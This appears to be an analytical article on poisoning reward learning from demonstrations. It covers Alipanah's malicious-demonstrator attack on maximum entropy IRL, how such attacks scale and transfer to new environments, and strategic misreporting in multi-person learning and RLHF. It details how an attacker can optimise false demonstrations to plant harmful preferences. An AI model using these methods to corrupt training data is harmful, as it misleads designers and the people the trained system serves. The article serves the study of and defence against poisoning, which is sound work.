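For example, suppose the two features record whether a trip reached the goal and whether it ended in a fall off a cliff, with true weights w* = (10, −10). The expert always reaches the goal and never falls, so his features are (1, 0) and his return is 10. The attacker reaches the goal on 60 per cent of trips and falls on 30 per cent, so his features are (0.6, 0.3), at a distance of 0.5 from the expert's, and his return is 3. If he supplies a tenth of the data, the learner's features are (0.96, 0.03) and its return falls from 10 to 9.3. The length of w* is about 14.1, so the bound on the loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 14.1 ≈ 0.71, slightly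 above the actual loss of 0.7.

To reach the bound, the attacker would have to move his features in the direction opposite to w*, which here means reaching the goal on about 65 per cent of trips and falling on the other 35. An attacker who uses his whole budget but aims at an angle θ from that direction causes a loss of δ · ε · ‖w*‖ · cos θ. In the example, he is about 8 degrees off, so the loss is 1 per cent below the maximum. If he had misjudged the true weights and been 60 degrees off, he would cause half the maximum loss. This is why a white-box attacker is a worst case, and why an attacker without a target should do less harm with the same ε.

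### CliffWorld and Four Rooms

Alipanah tested the attack in two grids. In CliffWorld, the agent has ten moves to reach a goal along the edge of a cliff. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and each move −1. In Four Rooms, the agent has fifty moves to find its way through narrow passages. The goal is worth +1, the hazardous cell −3 and each move −1. Alipanah gave every trajectory in a grid the same length because an episode that ends early can reveal something about the reward, and an agent could do well just by learning to control when episodes end.

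For each grid, Alipanah generated 1,000 trajectories each from an expert, the optimised attacker and a random policy. The expert favours better moves but doesn't always take the best one, as maximum entropy IRL assumes. Each training set held 1,000 trajectories, with a fraction δ from either the attacker or the random policy and the rest from the expert. Alipanah then inferred a reward from each set, trained a new policy from scratch on that reward, and measured the policy's true return. The results are averages over 30 random seeds in CliffWorld and 24 in Four Rooms.

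The random policy chose its moves by chance, within the same budget ε as the attacker. This makes it a better comparison than unrestricted noise, because any extra harm the attacker does must come from how he uses the budget.

The malicious demonstrator did far more harm in CliffWorld. With 10 per cent malicious data, the deployed policy lost about as much return as with 50 per cent random data. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, a conference poster by Alipanah and Pant (2025), puts the loss from 10 per cent malicious data at about 10 units of return and describes the decline as nearly linear in both δ and ε. As ε increased, the harm from random data levelled off, but the harm from malicious data kept growing. The false trajectories tended to run close to the cliff or over it, and Alipanah suggests that the algorithm may have inferred that cells near the edge were less dangerous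 than they were.

False demonstrations did less harm in Four Rooms. Malicious data was still more harmful than random data, but the gap was smaller, and the deployed policy performed badly only at the highest values of δ and ε. Alipanah offers three explanations: the larger state space makes harmful deviations harder to find, a few bad moves matter less over the longer horizon, and the penalties are milder.

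The return identity best supports the explanation based on penalties. If the features count goals, hazards and moves, the length of w* is about 14.2 in CliffWorld and 3.3 in Four Rooms. For the same δ and ε, the largest possible loss of return in Four Rooms is then about a quarter of that in CliffWorld. This roughly matches the plots, where return drops by about 100 in CliffWorld and by 25 to 30 in Four Rooms when ε = 10 and all the data is malicious. The identity does not include the horizon or the number of states. For a learner that matches total features, an extra visit to the hazard lowers return by 3 points whether the trajectory has ten moves or fifty. A larger state space could still protect the learner if it stops the attacker from using his full budget in the worst direction.

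### Is the damage disproportionate?

The identity is linear in δ, so a tenth of the data can cause only a tenth of the damage the attacker would do by supplying all of it. Alipanah calls the damage from a small share of malicious data disproportionately severe, but Alipanah's plotted losses, read approximately, fit the linear identity. The table gives the largest losses at each share, which occur at or near the loosest similarity budgets.

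| Malicious share | Drop in return, CliffWorld (ε up to 10) | Drop in return, Four Rooms (ε up to 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 |
| 25% | 25 | 20 |
| 50% | 55 | 40 |

When a tenth of the data is malicious, the return in CliffWorld drops by 10, about a tenth of the distance between the best and worst cases. The deployed policy earns about 16 with clean data and less than −80 with only malicious data at ε = 10. Returns vary this widely, even though the goal is worth only 10, because the agent can collect rewards repeatedly. It could not earn 16 by collecting the goal reward once, so it must earn that reward again for every move it spends at the goal, and it presumably pays the cliff penalty in the same way.

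"Disproportionate" is accurate as a comparison with random data. If 10 per cent malicious data does as much harm as 50 per cent random data, each malicious demonstration does about five times the harm of a random one. Alipanah also reports that malicious trajectories degrade performance by up to three times as much as the same share of random ones. For a learner that matches features, both comparisons should give the same ratio at any given ε, because random data also does harm in proportion to its share. The figures of three and five are therefore best read as rough estimates of the same advantage.

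The similarity budget matters as much as the contamination share. At ε = 0.5, replacing all the CliffWorld data with malicious trajectories lowers the return from about 16 to about 8. By the identity, an attacker with the same budget who supplied a tenth of the data would lower the return by about 0.8. The poster also reports that performance degrades less, even at high contamination shares, when the attacker stays close to the expert's features.

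The ten-unit loss comes from the loosest budgets, where the attacker hardly has to imitate the expert. If the features count the moves spent in each kind of cell, two ten-move trajectories are at most about 14.1 apart, so a budget of 10 allows very unusual behaviour. By the identity, an attacker who causes a 10-unit loss with a tenth of the data must collect about 100 units less reward than the expert, which in CliffWorld means spending nearly every move in the cliff. The experiments show that an attacker can do serious damage with 10 per cent of the data and that he can stay close to the expert's features, but not that he can do both at once.

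Individual false demonstrations can look false even when ε is small, because the budget applies to their average. In the two-feature example, the attacker averages 0.3 falls per demonstration, so 30 of his 100 demonstrations end at the bottom of the cliff. None of the expert's 900 do, so someone who watched the recordings would notice. Alipanah also tried to separate false trajectories from genuine ones automatically, with clearer results in Four Rooms than in CliffWorld.

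A loss proportional to the contamination can still be unacceptable. In the same example, the learner loses only 7 per cent of its return, but it goes over the cliff on 3 per cent of its trips. The bound applies to expected return, but a vehicle designer would probably care more about the falls.

### Policies that sample and policies that maximise

The return identity assumes that the deployed policy matches the average features of the data. An agent trained to maximise the learned reward may not match them. In the six-cell grid, such an agent never enters the puddle, although one honest walker in ten does. The policy that matches the features samples its actions because it maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains. The same learned reward can lead to very different amounts of damage under the two kinds of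 policy.

Suppose a decision has two actions, safe and unsafe. Genuine experts always choose the safe action and attackers always choose the unsafe one. If attackers supply a tenth of the data, maximum entropy IRL fits a reward for the safe action that is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for the unsafe one. A sampling policy then chooses the unsafe action 10 per cent of the time, as the identity requires, while a maximising policy never chooses it because its reward is lower.

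In general, the difference between the two rewards is ln((1 − δ)/δ), which is positive until the attackers supply half the data.

| Malicious share | Reward advantage of the safe action | Errors by a sampling policy | Errors by a maximising policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 30% | 0% |
| 49% | 0.04 | 49% | 0% |
| 51% | −0.04 | 51% | 100% |

The sampling policy loses return in proportion to δ. The maximising policy loses nothing until δ passes a threshold. Just past it, the policy loses the whole gap between the expert's return and the attacker's, which is about twice the loss the identity gives. The bound of δ · ε · ‖w*‖ can therefore fail for a maximising policy.

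Agents can also fall between sampling and maximising. If a designer doubles the learned reward before training a sampling policy, the error rate at 10 per cent contamination falls from 10 to about 1.2 per cent. Larger multipliers bring the policy closer to one that maximises the reward.

The threshold is one half only because the experts in this example are unanimous. When honest people disagree, a few false demonstrations may be enough to reverse the learned preference. Suppose honest walkers in the six-cell grid go through the puddle on 45 per cent of trips, perhaps because it is hard to see. If saboteurs who always go through it supply a tenth of the data, the share of puddle trips rises to 50.5 per cent, and the fitted puddle weight rises from −0.2 to just above zero. A maximising robot switches from always going round to always going through, and its true return drops from 6 to 3. A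 sampling robot goes through only slightly more often, and its return drops from 4.65 to about 4.49. The maximising robot had the higher return on clean data, but the attack reduced its return by about 18 times as much.

It is unclear which kind of policy Alipanah tested. The theorem assumes that the learner matches features, but Alipanah describes the policy deployed in the experiments as trained to maximise the inferred reward. Taken literally, that description means the theorem does not apply to the tested policy.

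The results look more like those of a sampling policy, because return declines almost linearly as δ rises, with no sign of a threshold. The spread across runs suggests that averaging has not masked thresholds in individual runs. If a tenth of the runs had failed completely and the rest were unharmed, the standard deviation in CliffWorld would be about 30, but the plotted spread at 10 per cent contamination is much smaller. This evidence is indirect, because a maximising agent that reached the goal one move late in every run would also lose about 10 units, without going near the cliff.

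An attacker's best plan also depends on the type of policy. Against a sampling policy, he can follow Alipanah's method and make his demonstrations as bad as the budget allows. Against a maximising policy, false demonstrations have no effect unless they change the preferred action, however bad they are. He would do better to use his whole budget on decisions where honest demonstrators are almost evenly split and the wrong choice has serious consequences.

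## What happens when the learned reward is used in a new environment

The bound of δ · ε · ‖w*‖ limits the loss only in the environment where people recorded the demonstrations, but designers often infer a reward to use it in another. Rawat and Rust describe the same motive in economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there is little evidence in its records of how people would behave under a lower one. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then used them to compute the effect of other tax rates. An error in the estimated preferences would be hard to catch because there is little past behaviour to compare the predictions with.

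In each new environment, an agent with a learned reward works out afresh how to collect as much of that reward as possible. A wrong weight on something rare in the training environment may have had no effect there, but it can determine everything the agent does in an environment where that thing is common. A corrupted cloned policy can also fail in a new environment, but it has no reward to maximise, so it will not plan a long route to a goal chosen by an attacker.

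### How each choice narrows the possible rewards

Suppose a demonstrator who never makes mistakes goes round the puddle in the six-cell grid. Her route takes four moves, and the alternative takes two moves and a puddle. Her route must be at least as good, so 4w_move ≥ 2w_move + w_puddle, which simplifies to w_puddle ≤ 2w_move. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the weights that satisfy this inequality lie on or to one side of a line through the origin, a region called a half-space.

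Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the general form of this inequality, which they take from Ng and Russell. If an expert in state s chooses action a when she could have chosen b, then

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) is the feature expectations of taking a in s and following the expert's policy from then on. Each demonstrated choice gives one inequality for every alternative action. The weights that satisfy the inequalities for every state are those that make the expert's whole policy optimal.

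Their example is the puddle grid turned upside down, with a grey cell in place of the puddle and a discount factor of 0.9. The weights fit the expert's policy exactly when a white cell is worth zero or less and the grey cell is at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. A single demonstration that starts on the far side of the grey cell establishes both conditions. A demonstration of the same policy from a different starting cell shows only that neither kind of cell is worth more than zero and that grey is no better than white, so the two could be equally bad.

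Brown and Niekum prove that any weights in the remaining region give a policy as good as the expert's, unless they make the reward constant. But the proof covers only the environment that produced the inequalities. With a weight of −1 per move, puddle weights of −3 and −20 both make the robot go round the puddle in the six-cell grid. If going round took ten extra moves, the robot would drive through the water with a puddle weight of −3 but still go round with −20. The demonstrations could not distinguish the two weights because the detour never added more than two moves.

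### A teacher who picks the demonstrations

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing training data that leads a learner to a particular model, usually with as few examples as possible. Brown and Niekum's algorithm first computes the half-spaces for the expert's policy and removes the redundant ones. It then generates a demonstration from each possible starting state and repeatedly picks the one that covers the most remaining half-spaces.

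They tested it on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. On average, the learner chose wrongly in 0.7 per cent of states after about 17 demonstrated moves, which the algorithm found in under a second. An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of the remaining region. On its most thorough setting, it ran for almost three hours and stopped at about eight moves, and the learner still chose wrongly in 19 per cent of states.

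A dishonest teacher could run the same algorithm with a false reward. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes training-set poisoning as a use of machine teaching in which an attacker chooses the data to manipulate the resulting system. Brown and Niekum suggest studying malicious demonstrations this way in future work. Their algorithm's guarantees also assume error-free demonstrations and a learner that rejects any weights that violate one of the inequalities. In maximum entropy IRL, a choice is evidence of a tendency, so a false demonstration shifts the learned weights without ruling any out.

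Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a method closer to the one Alipanah attacked. Their learner uses a version of maximum causal entropy IRL that updates its weights after each demonstration, and their teacher picks the next demonstration in response. If the teacher knows how the learner updates and can always find a demonstration that pushes the weights in nearly the right direction, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Halving the permitted error therefore adds a roughly fixed number of demonstrations.

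Another experiment used a simple driving simulator and a teacher who did not know the learning algorithm. The learner had already learned to avoid cars and stones. After every five demonstrations, the teacher tested the learner and picked the situation where its driving fell furthest short to demonstrate next. The teacher mostly chose lanes with grass, pedestrians or a car-pool restriction, which were new to the learner. The learner improved much faster than with random demonstrations. But when the reward depended on a combination of features that the learner's reward function could not represent, the teacher kept demonstrating what the learner could not learn, and did worse overall than random choice. An attacker would also be limited to teaching preferences that the learner's reward function can represent.

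Kamalaruban and colleagues write that this fast convergence suggests the learner is vulnerable to poisoning, but they did not run an attack. Their teacher was honest and supplied every demonstration during teaching, whereas a poisoner's demonstrations are usually mixed with honest ones.

A learner that assumes its demonstrator is trying to teach it may be easier to manipulate. Brown and Niekum also built such a learner. It favours rewards that make the demonstrations look both correct and well chosen. If the demonstrations never show a preference between two features, the learner infers that there is none, because a good teacher would have shown it. This assumption helped it learn faster in a simulated ball-sorting task with honest teachers. With a dishonest teacher, it would presumably draw false conclusions from what the demonstrations leave out as well as from what they show.

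### One per cent of the data, all of the evidence

If honest demonstrators never have a chance to encounter a feature, their demonstrations can't counter an attacker's influence on the reward learned for it. The following example is hypothetical, and nobody has tested it experimentally.

A delivery robot works at a site with two gates. From the main gate, it can take a paved route of two moves or a paved route of four. From the side gate, it can take a paved route of two moves or a route of four moves that crosses a flower bed. The reward has two features, the number of moves and the number of flower beds crossed, with true weights of −1 and −10. All 990 honest demonstrators start at the main gate, where 872 take the short route and 118 take the long one. Ten attackers start at the side gate, and nine of them cross the flower bed.

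Maximum entropy IRL sets the difference in total weight between two routes equal to the logarithm of the odds. At the main gate, the odds of 872 to 118 have a logarithm of 2.0, and the routes differ by two moves, so the method correctly infers a weight of −1 per move. At the side gate, the odds of nine to one have a logarithm of 2.2. The attackers accepted two extra moves to reach the flower bed, so its weight must be 2.2 + 2 = 4.2. The fitted model reproduces the choices at both gates exactly, so the honest data does not lower the flower-bed weight.

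The designer then trains a robot to maximise this reward and deploys it at a new site. The paved route there takes six moves and passes five flower beds. The robot can cross each bed once, and each crossing adds two moves. Under the learned reward, each crossing gains 4.2 − 2 = 2.2, so the robot crosses all five. The table compares this robot with one trained only on the honest demonstrations, for which the flower-bed weight stays at its starting value of zero.

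| Where the robot starts | Honest data: route and true return | Poisoned data: route and true return |
|---|---|---|
| Training site, main gate | Short paved route, −2 | Short paved route, −2 |
| Training site, side gate | Paved route, −2 | Through the flower bed, −14 |
| New site | Paved route, −6 | Through all five flower beds, −66 |

If one trip in a hundred at the training site starts from the side gate, the attack lowers the true reward by an average of 0.12 per trip there. At the new site it lowers it by 60 on every trip, 500 times as much. A test from the main gate would show nothing wrong. The robot trained on honest data isn't safe either, because it would drive across a flower bed to save a single move, but it never goes out of its way to reach one.

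No number of extra honest demonstrations from the main gate would help. Nine honest trips from the side gate, all on the paved route, would reduce the flower-bed weight to 1.9, too low to justify a two-move detour. Making the weight negative would take 66 such trips. The designer could also penalise large weights during fitting, which would shrink the flower-bed weight because so few demonstrations support it.

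The example depends on what choices the honest demonstrators had. If the main gate had also offered a route through a flower bed, their avoidance of it would have weakened the attackers' influence on the learned reward. The attackers in the example can also choose where their trajectories begin, but those of Alipanah's attacker have to begin where the environment starts them. In CliffWorld and Four Rooms, Alipanah scored each policy in the same grid that produced its demonstrations, so those results do not measure harm in a new environment.

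### Separating the reward from the environment

Some IRL methods aim to recover a reward that will work in other environments. The best known is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017. "Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two parts of the learner, not to an attacker. A policy produces trajectories, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from the expert's. As Alipanah explains, an earlier method of this kind leaves no usable reward, because once the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. A discriminator's scores can also depend on which states are easy to reach in training, and this may differ in a new environment.

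Fu and colleagues addressed this by giving the score for a step from s to s′ a fixed form:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. h is meant to absorb the shaping, while g keeps the reward itself. The designer then discards h and uses g in the new environment.

For g to match the true reward, that reward must depend only on the state. In the earlier puddle example, the shaped reward for leaving the start depends on whether the robot enters the puddle or goes up, so no function of the current state alone can reproduce it.

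The environment also has to connect its states in the right way, even when the result of every move is certain. Suppose the six cells are coloured like a chessboard and every move leads to a neighbouring cell of the other colour. Black cells have a potential of 3 and white cells zero. With γ = 1, leaving a white cell adds 3 and leaving a black one subtracts 3, whichever way the robot goes. Because this shaping depends only on the current state, g can include it. It does no harm in the original grid, where the additions and subtractions cancel on both routes. But in a new environment where the robot can stand still, the robot could collect 3 points for every step it waits on a white cell and might never leave. If it had been able to stand still in training, g could not have included this shaping, because the extra reward for a step would have depended on whether the robot moved.

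Demonstrations from several environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier results that a reward can transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics (transition rules). The method first cycles through the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then requests demonstrations wherever they would most reduce its uncertainty. The paper reports guarantees for transfer to any dynamics, and the method needed fewer demonstrations in practice. A learner that picks the environments takes some of that choice away from an attacker, but because it relies on fewer demonstrations, an attacker who answers its requests might have more influence with each one.

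None of these methods is designed to remove a planted preference. The false flower-bed weight is not a shaping term, because it changes which route is best. A method that recovers portable rewards should therefore carry it to the new site along with the genuine ones. This follows from the definitions, but there is very little experimental evidence on it. *Adversarial Attacks in Imitation Learning (AIRL)*, a project page by Alipanah (2025), describes attacks on adversarial IRL without access to the model's parameters, in environments that differed between training and testing. The page reports "important vulnerabilities in the transfer learning setting" but gives no figures, so it does not show how large the effect is. In a thesis, Alipanah tested only maximum entropy IRL and cautions against assuming that other methods are equally vulnerable.

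### Keeping every reward that fits

A designer can keep every reward that fits the demonstrations, called the feasible set, instead of picking one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines this set for an optimal expert and for one whose distance from optimal is within a known range, but argues that the concept is too limited and proposes a replacement. Kim and colleagues' method relies on declared skill levels and keeps only the rewards in every demonstrator's feasible set.

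Each new demonstrator can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues show that, with rewards scaled to add up to one, the set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's declared distance from optimal is below α/n. Here α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs absent from the existing data, and n is the number of pairs that data covers. If the data covers 20 pairs and the new demonstrator spends half their time on other pairs, the threshold is 0.025.

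An honest new demonstrator who meets this condition rules out only incorrect rewards. An attacker can also meet it by giving demonstrations where nobody else has and claiming to be an expert, and this may rule out correct rewards. The attacker's share of the data hardly matters, because a reward must be consistent with every demonstrator to stay in the set. In this respect, the method is more vulnerable than maximum entropy IRL, where honest demonstrations of the same choice can outweigh the attacker's.

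The designer still has to choose a reward from the set. Kim and colleagues adapt Lazzati and Metelli's idea of using the set's centroid, or average. In the flower-bed example, if the move weight is fixed at −1 and the flower-bed weight can be anything from −10 to 10, the average is zero with data from the main gate alone. One attacker who starts at the side gate, crosses the flower bed and is mistaken for a perfect expert rules out every weight below 2, which raises the average to 6.

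If a genuine expert then takes the paved route from the side gate, her choice rules out every weight above 2. Only a weight of 2 remains, which makes the two routes equally good. A designer who measured uncertainty by the size of the remaining region, as Cakmak and Lopes do, would conclude that none remained, even though the two demonstrators contradict each other. Brown and Niekum found that the same problem occurs with honest data. When an expert demonstrated two equally good actions in one state, the region's volume fell to zero and the algorithm stopped, although the data contained no evidence about how two other kinds of cell compared.

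The designer also can't rely on contradictions to empty the set of rewards. In Kim and colleagues' version, a constant reward always remains, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. They tested their method in a grid and in language-model fine-tuning to study imperfect demonstrators rather than hostile ones.

Inspecting the feasible set before choosing a reward helps the designer. With only the main-gate data, the set contains flower-bed weights from −10 to 10, which shows the designer that they should collect trusted demonstrations from the side gate before moving the robot. Once the attacker has contributed, the weights range from 2 to 10, and this narrower range seems well supported unless the designer also checks how many people's demonstrations produced it.

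## When demonstrators have their own interests

People who share a system often want different things from it, so their demonstrations can contradict each other. One of them may also demonstrate a task untruthfully so that the resulting system serves her better. Unlike a saboteur, such a strategic demonstrator wants the system to work.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot vacuum cleaner that runs for an hour a day. Each of them steers it for one run as a demonstration, and it then spends as long in the kitchen each day as the average of their demonstrations. Ann wants it to spend 30 minutes there and Ben wants 10. If both demonstrate honestly, it spends 20. Ben can lower that to 15 by keeping it out of the kitchen during his demonstration. But if Ann expects this, she can keep it in the kitchen for her whole hour, which raises the average to 30, exactly what she wanted. Ben cannot lower it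 again, because he is already demonstrating zero minutes. Ann gets her way only because she can exaggerate her preference by 30 minutes, while Ben can exaggerate his by only 10.

### From one person to several

In an assistance game, a robot acts on behalf of a person whose goal it does not know at first. With only one person, strategic behaviour can help, because she and the robot share a goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, a sideways block suits both shapes and an upward block suits only the second. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape and interprets each move as if the person were working alone, she cannot stop it from building the second shape, even if she wants the first. The problem disappears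 if both treat moves as messages, because someone who wants the second shape then always places the block upward, and a sideways block can only mean the first.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that serves several people with different wishes. Each person has a private reward function. The robot should maximise some combination of these functions, such as their sum, but it sees only demonstrations. Each person h cares about the learning phase, when she performs the task herself, and about deployment, when the robot performs it:

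U_h = α_h V(own demonstrations) + (1 − α_h) V(robot's policy)

Here V is the expected return under her own reward function, and α_h, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight of the learning phase. This weight rises with the number of demonstrations she gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts. Ann steers the vacuum cleaner once, and it may then run every day for years, so her α_h is close to zero.

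### Gibbard's theorem

A voter whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for her second choice, so her best vote depends on how the others vote. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that nearly every procedure for turning individual choices into a collective one has this problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to learning from demonstrations, treating the demonstrations as votes and the robot's behaviour as the result. They call a learning method straightforward if every demonstrator has a dominant strategy, a way of demonstrating that serves her best whatever the others do. When α is small enough, the only straightforward deterministic methods are those in which one person decides alone and those that can produce only two trajectories.

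A person who decides alone has no reason to misrepresent what she wants. When a group chooses between two outcomes, nobody gains by supporting the one she likes less. A third outcome gives people a reason to abandon their favourite to block something worse.

Randomness allows a few more straightforward methods. For example, the robot can pick one person at random and copy her demonstration. This is straightforward because what she demonstrates matters only if she is picked. Gibbard proved in a second theorem, from 1978, that every straightforward random method is a lottery over methods that each either allow only two possible outcomes or leave the choice to one person.

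Economists usually avoid these theorems by restricting what people can want or by using payments. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up with the same main title, argue that neither suits their problem. A common restriction is that each person has one ideal outcome and likes others less the further they are from it, but the rewards behind real demonstrations often have several peaks. Their model also excludes payments between the users and the system.

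### An attack on maximum entropy IRL

A method that fails Gibbard's test might still be hard to exploit in practice, so Fickinger and colleagues tried to exploit one. Their learner applies maximum entropy IRL to everyone's pooled demonstrations. In the experiment, two people each gave one trajectory in a 5-by-6 grid, with three features and a horizon of 40 moves.

The second person was free to mislead. Since the fitted model matches the average features of the data, she wants that average to equal μ*, the features she would get from a robot that served her alone. With two demonstrations in the pool, hers should therefore have the features

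2μ* − φ(ξ₁)

where φ(ξ₁) stands for the features of the first person's trajectory. Ann's answer to Ben follows the same formula: 2 × 30 − 0 = 60. A solver looked for the demonstration that best balanced closeness to this target against the reward she would collect while demonstrating. It searches over occupancy measures, as Alipanah's saboteur does.

The second person's reward weights were 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person's weights were 1, 0 and 0, both valued the first feature, and her best strategy was to demonstrate honestly. When his weights were 0, 0 and 1, he valued only the third feature, to which she was indifferent, and by the solver's calculation a false demonstration served her better than an honest one. These are only two cases, and the paper doesn't report how much she gained. The solver is also approximate, because it uses average features in place of what the robot will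 do.

Some voting rules are safe in practice because a profitable lie is too hard to compute. In the follow-up, Fickinger and colleagues show that demonstrators don't face this obstacle here, since each can compute her best response in polynomial time, and doing so took very little time in their grid. Typically she acts as if she likes or dislikes something more than she does. However, she needs to know the total features of everyone else's demonstrations, which an ordinary user may have to guess.

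### What a false demonstration costs

Ann's false demonstration gets her the vacuum cleaner she wants, but it leaves her with a spotless kitchen and a dusty living room on the day she records it. Fickinger and colleagues ask when such drawbacks are large enough to keep people honest.

In their model, people take turns operating a robot, and each picks from a fixed list of options T times. The person choosing knows what every option is worth to her and receives that reward at once. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards, and after everyone has finished it makes one choice of its own. A person's truthfulness, γ, is the share of her turns in which she picks a best option (it has nothing to do with the discount factor). Let R* be the value of her best option and Δ the gap between that and the next best. If

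T > R* / ((1 − γ)Δ)

then any strategy with truthfulness below γ leaves her worse off than a truthful one, whatever the others do.

A demonstrator less truthful than γ misleads the robot in more than (1 − γ)T turns and loses at least Δ on each. She can gain at most R*, by changing the robot's one choice from something worthless to her favourite. With R* = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 50, so with more than 50 turns she never benefits from misleading the robot in more than a tenth of them. However many turns she has, she would lose more than she could gain by using more than five false ones, because five already lose her at least 0.5.

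If the robot counts only each person's most frequent choice as her vote, five false turns in 50 make no difference. She would have to mislead in about half her turns to change that vote, so with these numbers honest voting is a dominant strategy whenever each person has more than ten turns. This method has no dictator and allows any number of outcomes, but Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule it out because the demonstrations themselves matter to the people who give them.

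However, the robot in this model acts only once. If it acts 1,000 times, the demonstrator can gain up to 1,000 times as much by lying, and by the same reasoning the threshold rises from 50 turns to 50,000. People usually train a robot to do far more work than they put into demonstrating, so the reward they would lose by demonstrating dishonestly will rarely be enough to guarantee honesty. The grid experiment in the follow-up gives this some support, since the strategic demonstrator became honest only when the weight on her own demonstration passed about 100. That weight isn't a ratio of rewards, though, because the solver measured the robot's side of the trade-off in squared feature distance.

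Even a loss too small to guarantee honesty can make lying less common. Suppose three people choose among three options by plurality vote, with ties broken at random, and each person's values for the options add up to 1. Ann's values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. If Ann votes for her favourite, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. When people vote by carrying out an option instead of naming it, she also receives the value of the option she carries out, so she gets about 0.83 on average by voting for her favourite and 0.8 by voting for her second choice.

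| How Ann votes | For her favourite | For her second choice |
|---|---|---|
| By announcing | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| By demonstrating | 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83 | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 |

She should lie if she is announcing and be honest if she is demonstrating. Fickinger and colleagues prove that anyone who could benefit from lying in a demonstration could also benefit from lying in an announcement. They report that one ninth of preference profiles (the possible sets of values for one person) can be manipulated by announcing but not by demonstrating. Their follow-up puts the manipulable share at a third for announcing and a ninth for demonstrating, which makes the difference two ninths rather than one. A direct calculation supports the later figures. Lying in an announcement can help when the second choice's value is more than a third, which is true of a third of all profiles. Lying in a demonstration can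 help only when twice the second choice's value exceeds the favourite's value plus a third, which is true of a ninth.

Honest demonstrations don't guarantee a good compromise either. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only if she has not made it before. To keep earning rewards, she has to choose her next favorite each time, so the robot learns her whole ranking. In the worst case, the best possible total still exceeds the robot's by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

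### Why the cost does not deter a saboteur

Demonstrating a task badly hurts people who want it done well. A saboteur who wants the vacuum cleaner to miss the dirt loses nothing by demonstrating a route that misses it. That route is the best option under his own reward function, so he counts as perfectly truthful in this model. A method that encourages honesty only encourages him to demonstrate the harm he wants. If he generates his recordings on a computer, as Alipanah did in the experiments, he also avoids the dirty floor that a physical demonstration would leave.

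The follow-up gives the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had read people's work accounts, where people face consequences for profanity. Those consequences would come from employers and colleagues, not from the task itself. They might well have stopped bored pranksters, but they would do little against someone with a stolen account.

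### Truthful feedback when lying is free

Many systems, including chatbots, learn a reward from people's comparisons of two outputs. A false comparison takes no more effort than a true one and has no direct consequences for the person who makes it, so the natural deterrent to misreporting disappears. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study people who misreport their own preferences to sway the final policy, rather than outsiders who alter other people's comparisons. They prove that under one existing method, which tries to maximise the group's total welfare, a single strategic person can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, one person disagrees strongly with everyone else and gets her way by exaggerating her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

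Fully preventing manipulation can greatly reduce total welfare. A method is strategyproof if honesty is always a dominant strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem and a related one by Mark Satterthwaite to prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare.

Their own method uses medians and allows a small incentive to lie. Suppose Cat moves in with Ann and Ben and wants 20 minutes in the kitchen. The median of Ann's 30, Ben's 10 and Cat's 20 is 20, and it stays 20 if Ann claims 60 or Ben claims zero. The method estimates each person's reward weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median of each weight. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Quadrupling the number of comparisons a person makes halves the limit on what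 she can gain by lying, provided the comparisons cover the whole range of policies the system might adopt. With enough people and enough comparisons from each, the policy approaches the best one for the group, but the number of comparisons per person has to grow faster than the square of the number of people.

The guarantee also assumes that a policy can set the average of each feature independently of the others. The vacuum cleaner example violates this assumption if the features are minutes spent in the kitchen and minutes spent in the living room, because more time in one room leaves less of the hour for the other. The guarantee also requires the rewards to be linear in known features, as in the usual form of IRL.

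Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe two alternatives. The first is to use payments that make truthful reporting worthwhile, which several research groups have designed but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider often impractical. The second, from Hao and Duan, is to weight each person's influence by their past accuracy. Hao and Duan assume that people want to move the estimated reward, but a real user is more likely to care about what the system ends up doing.

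### Hiding a goal from an observer

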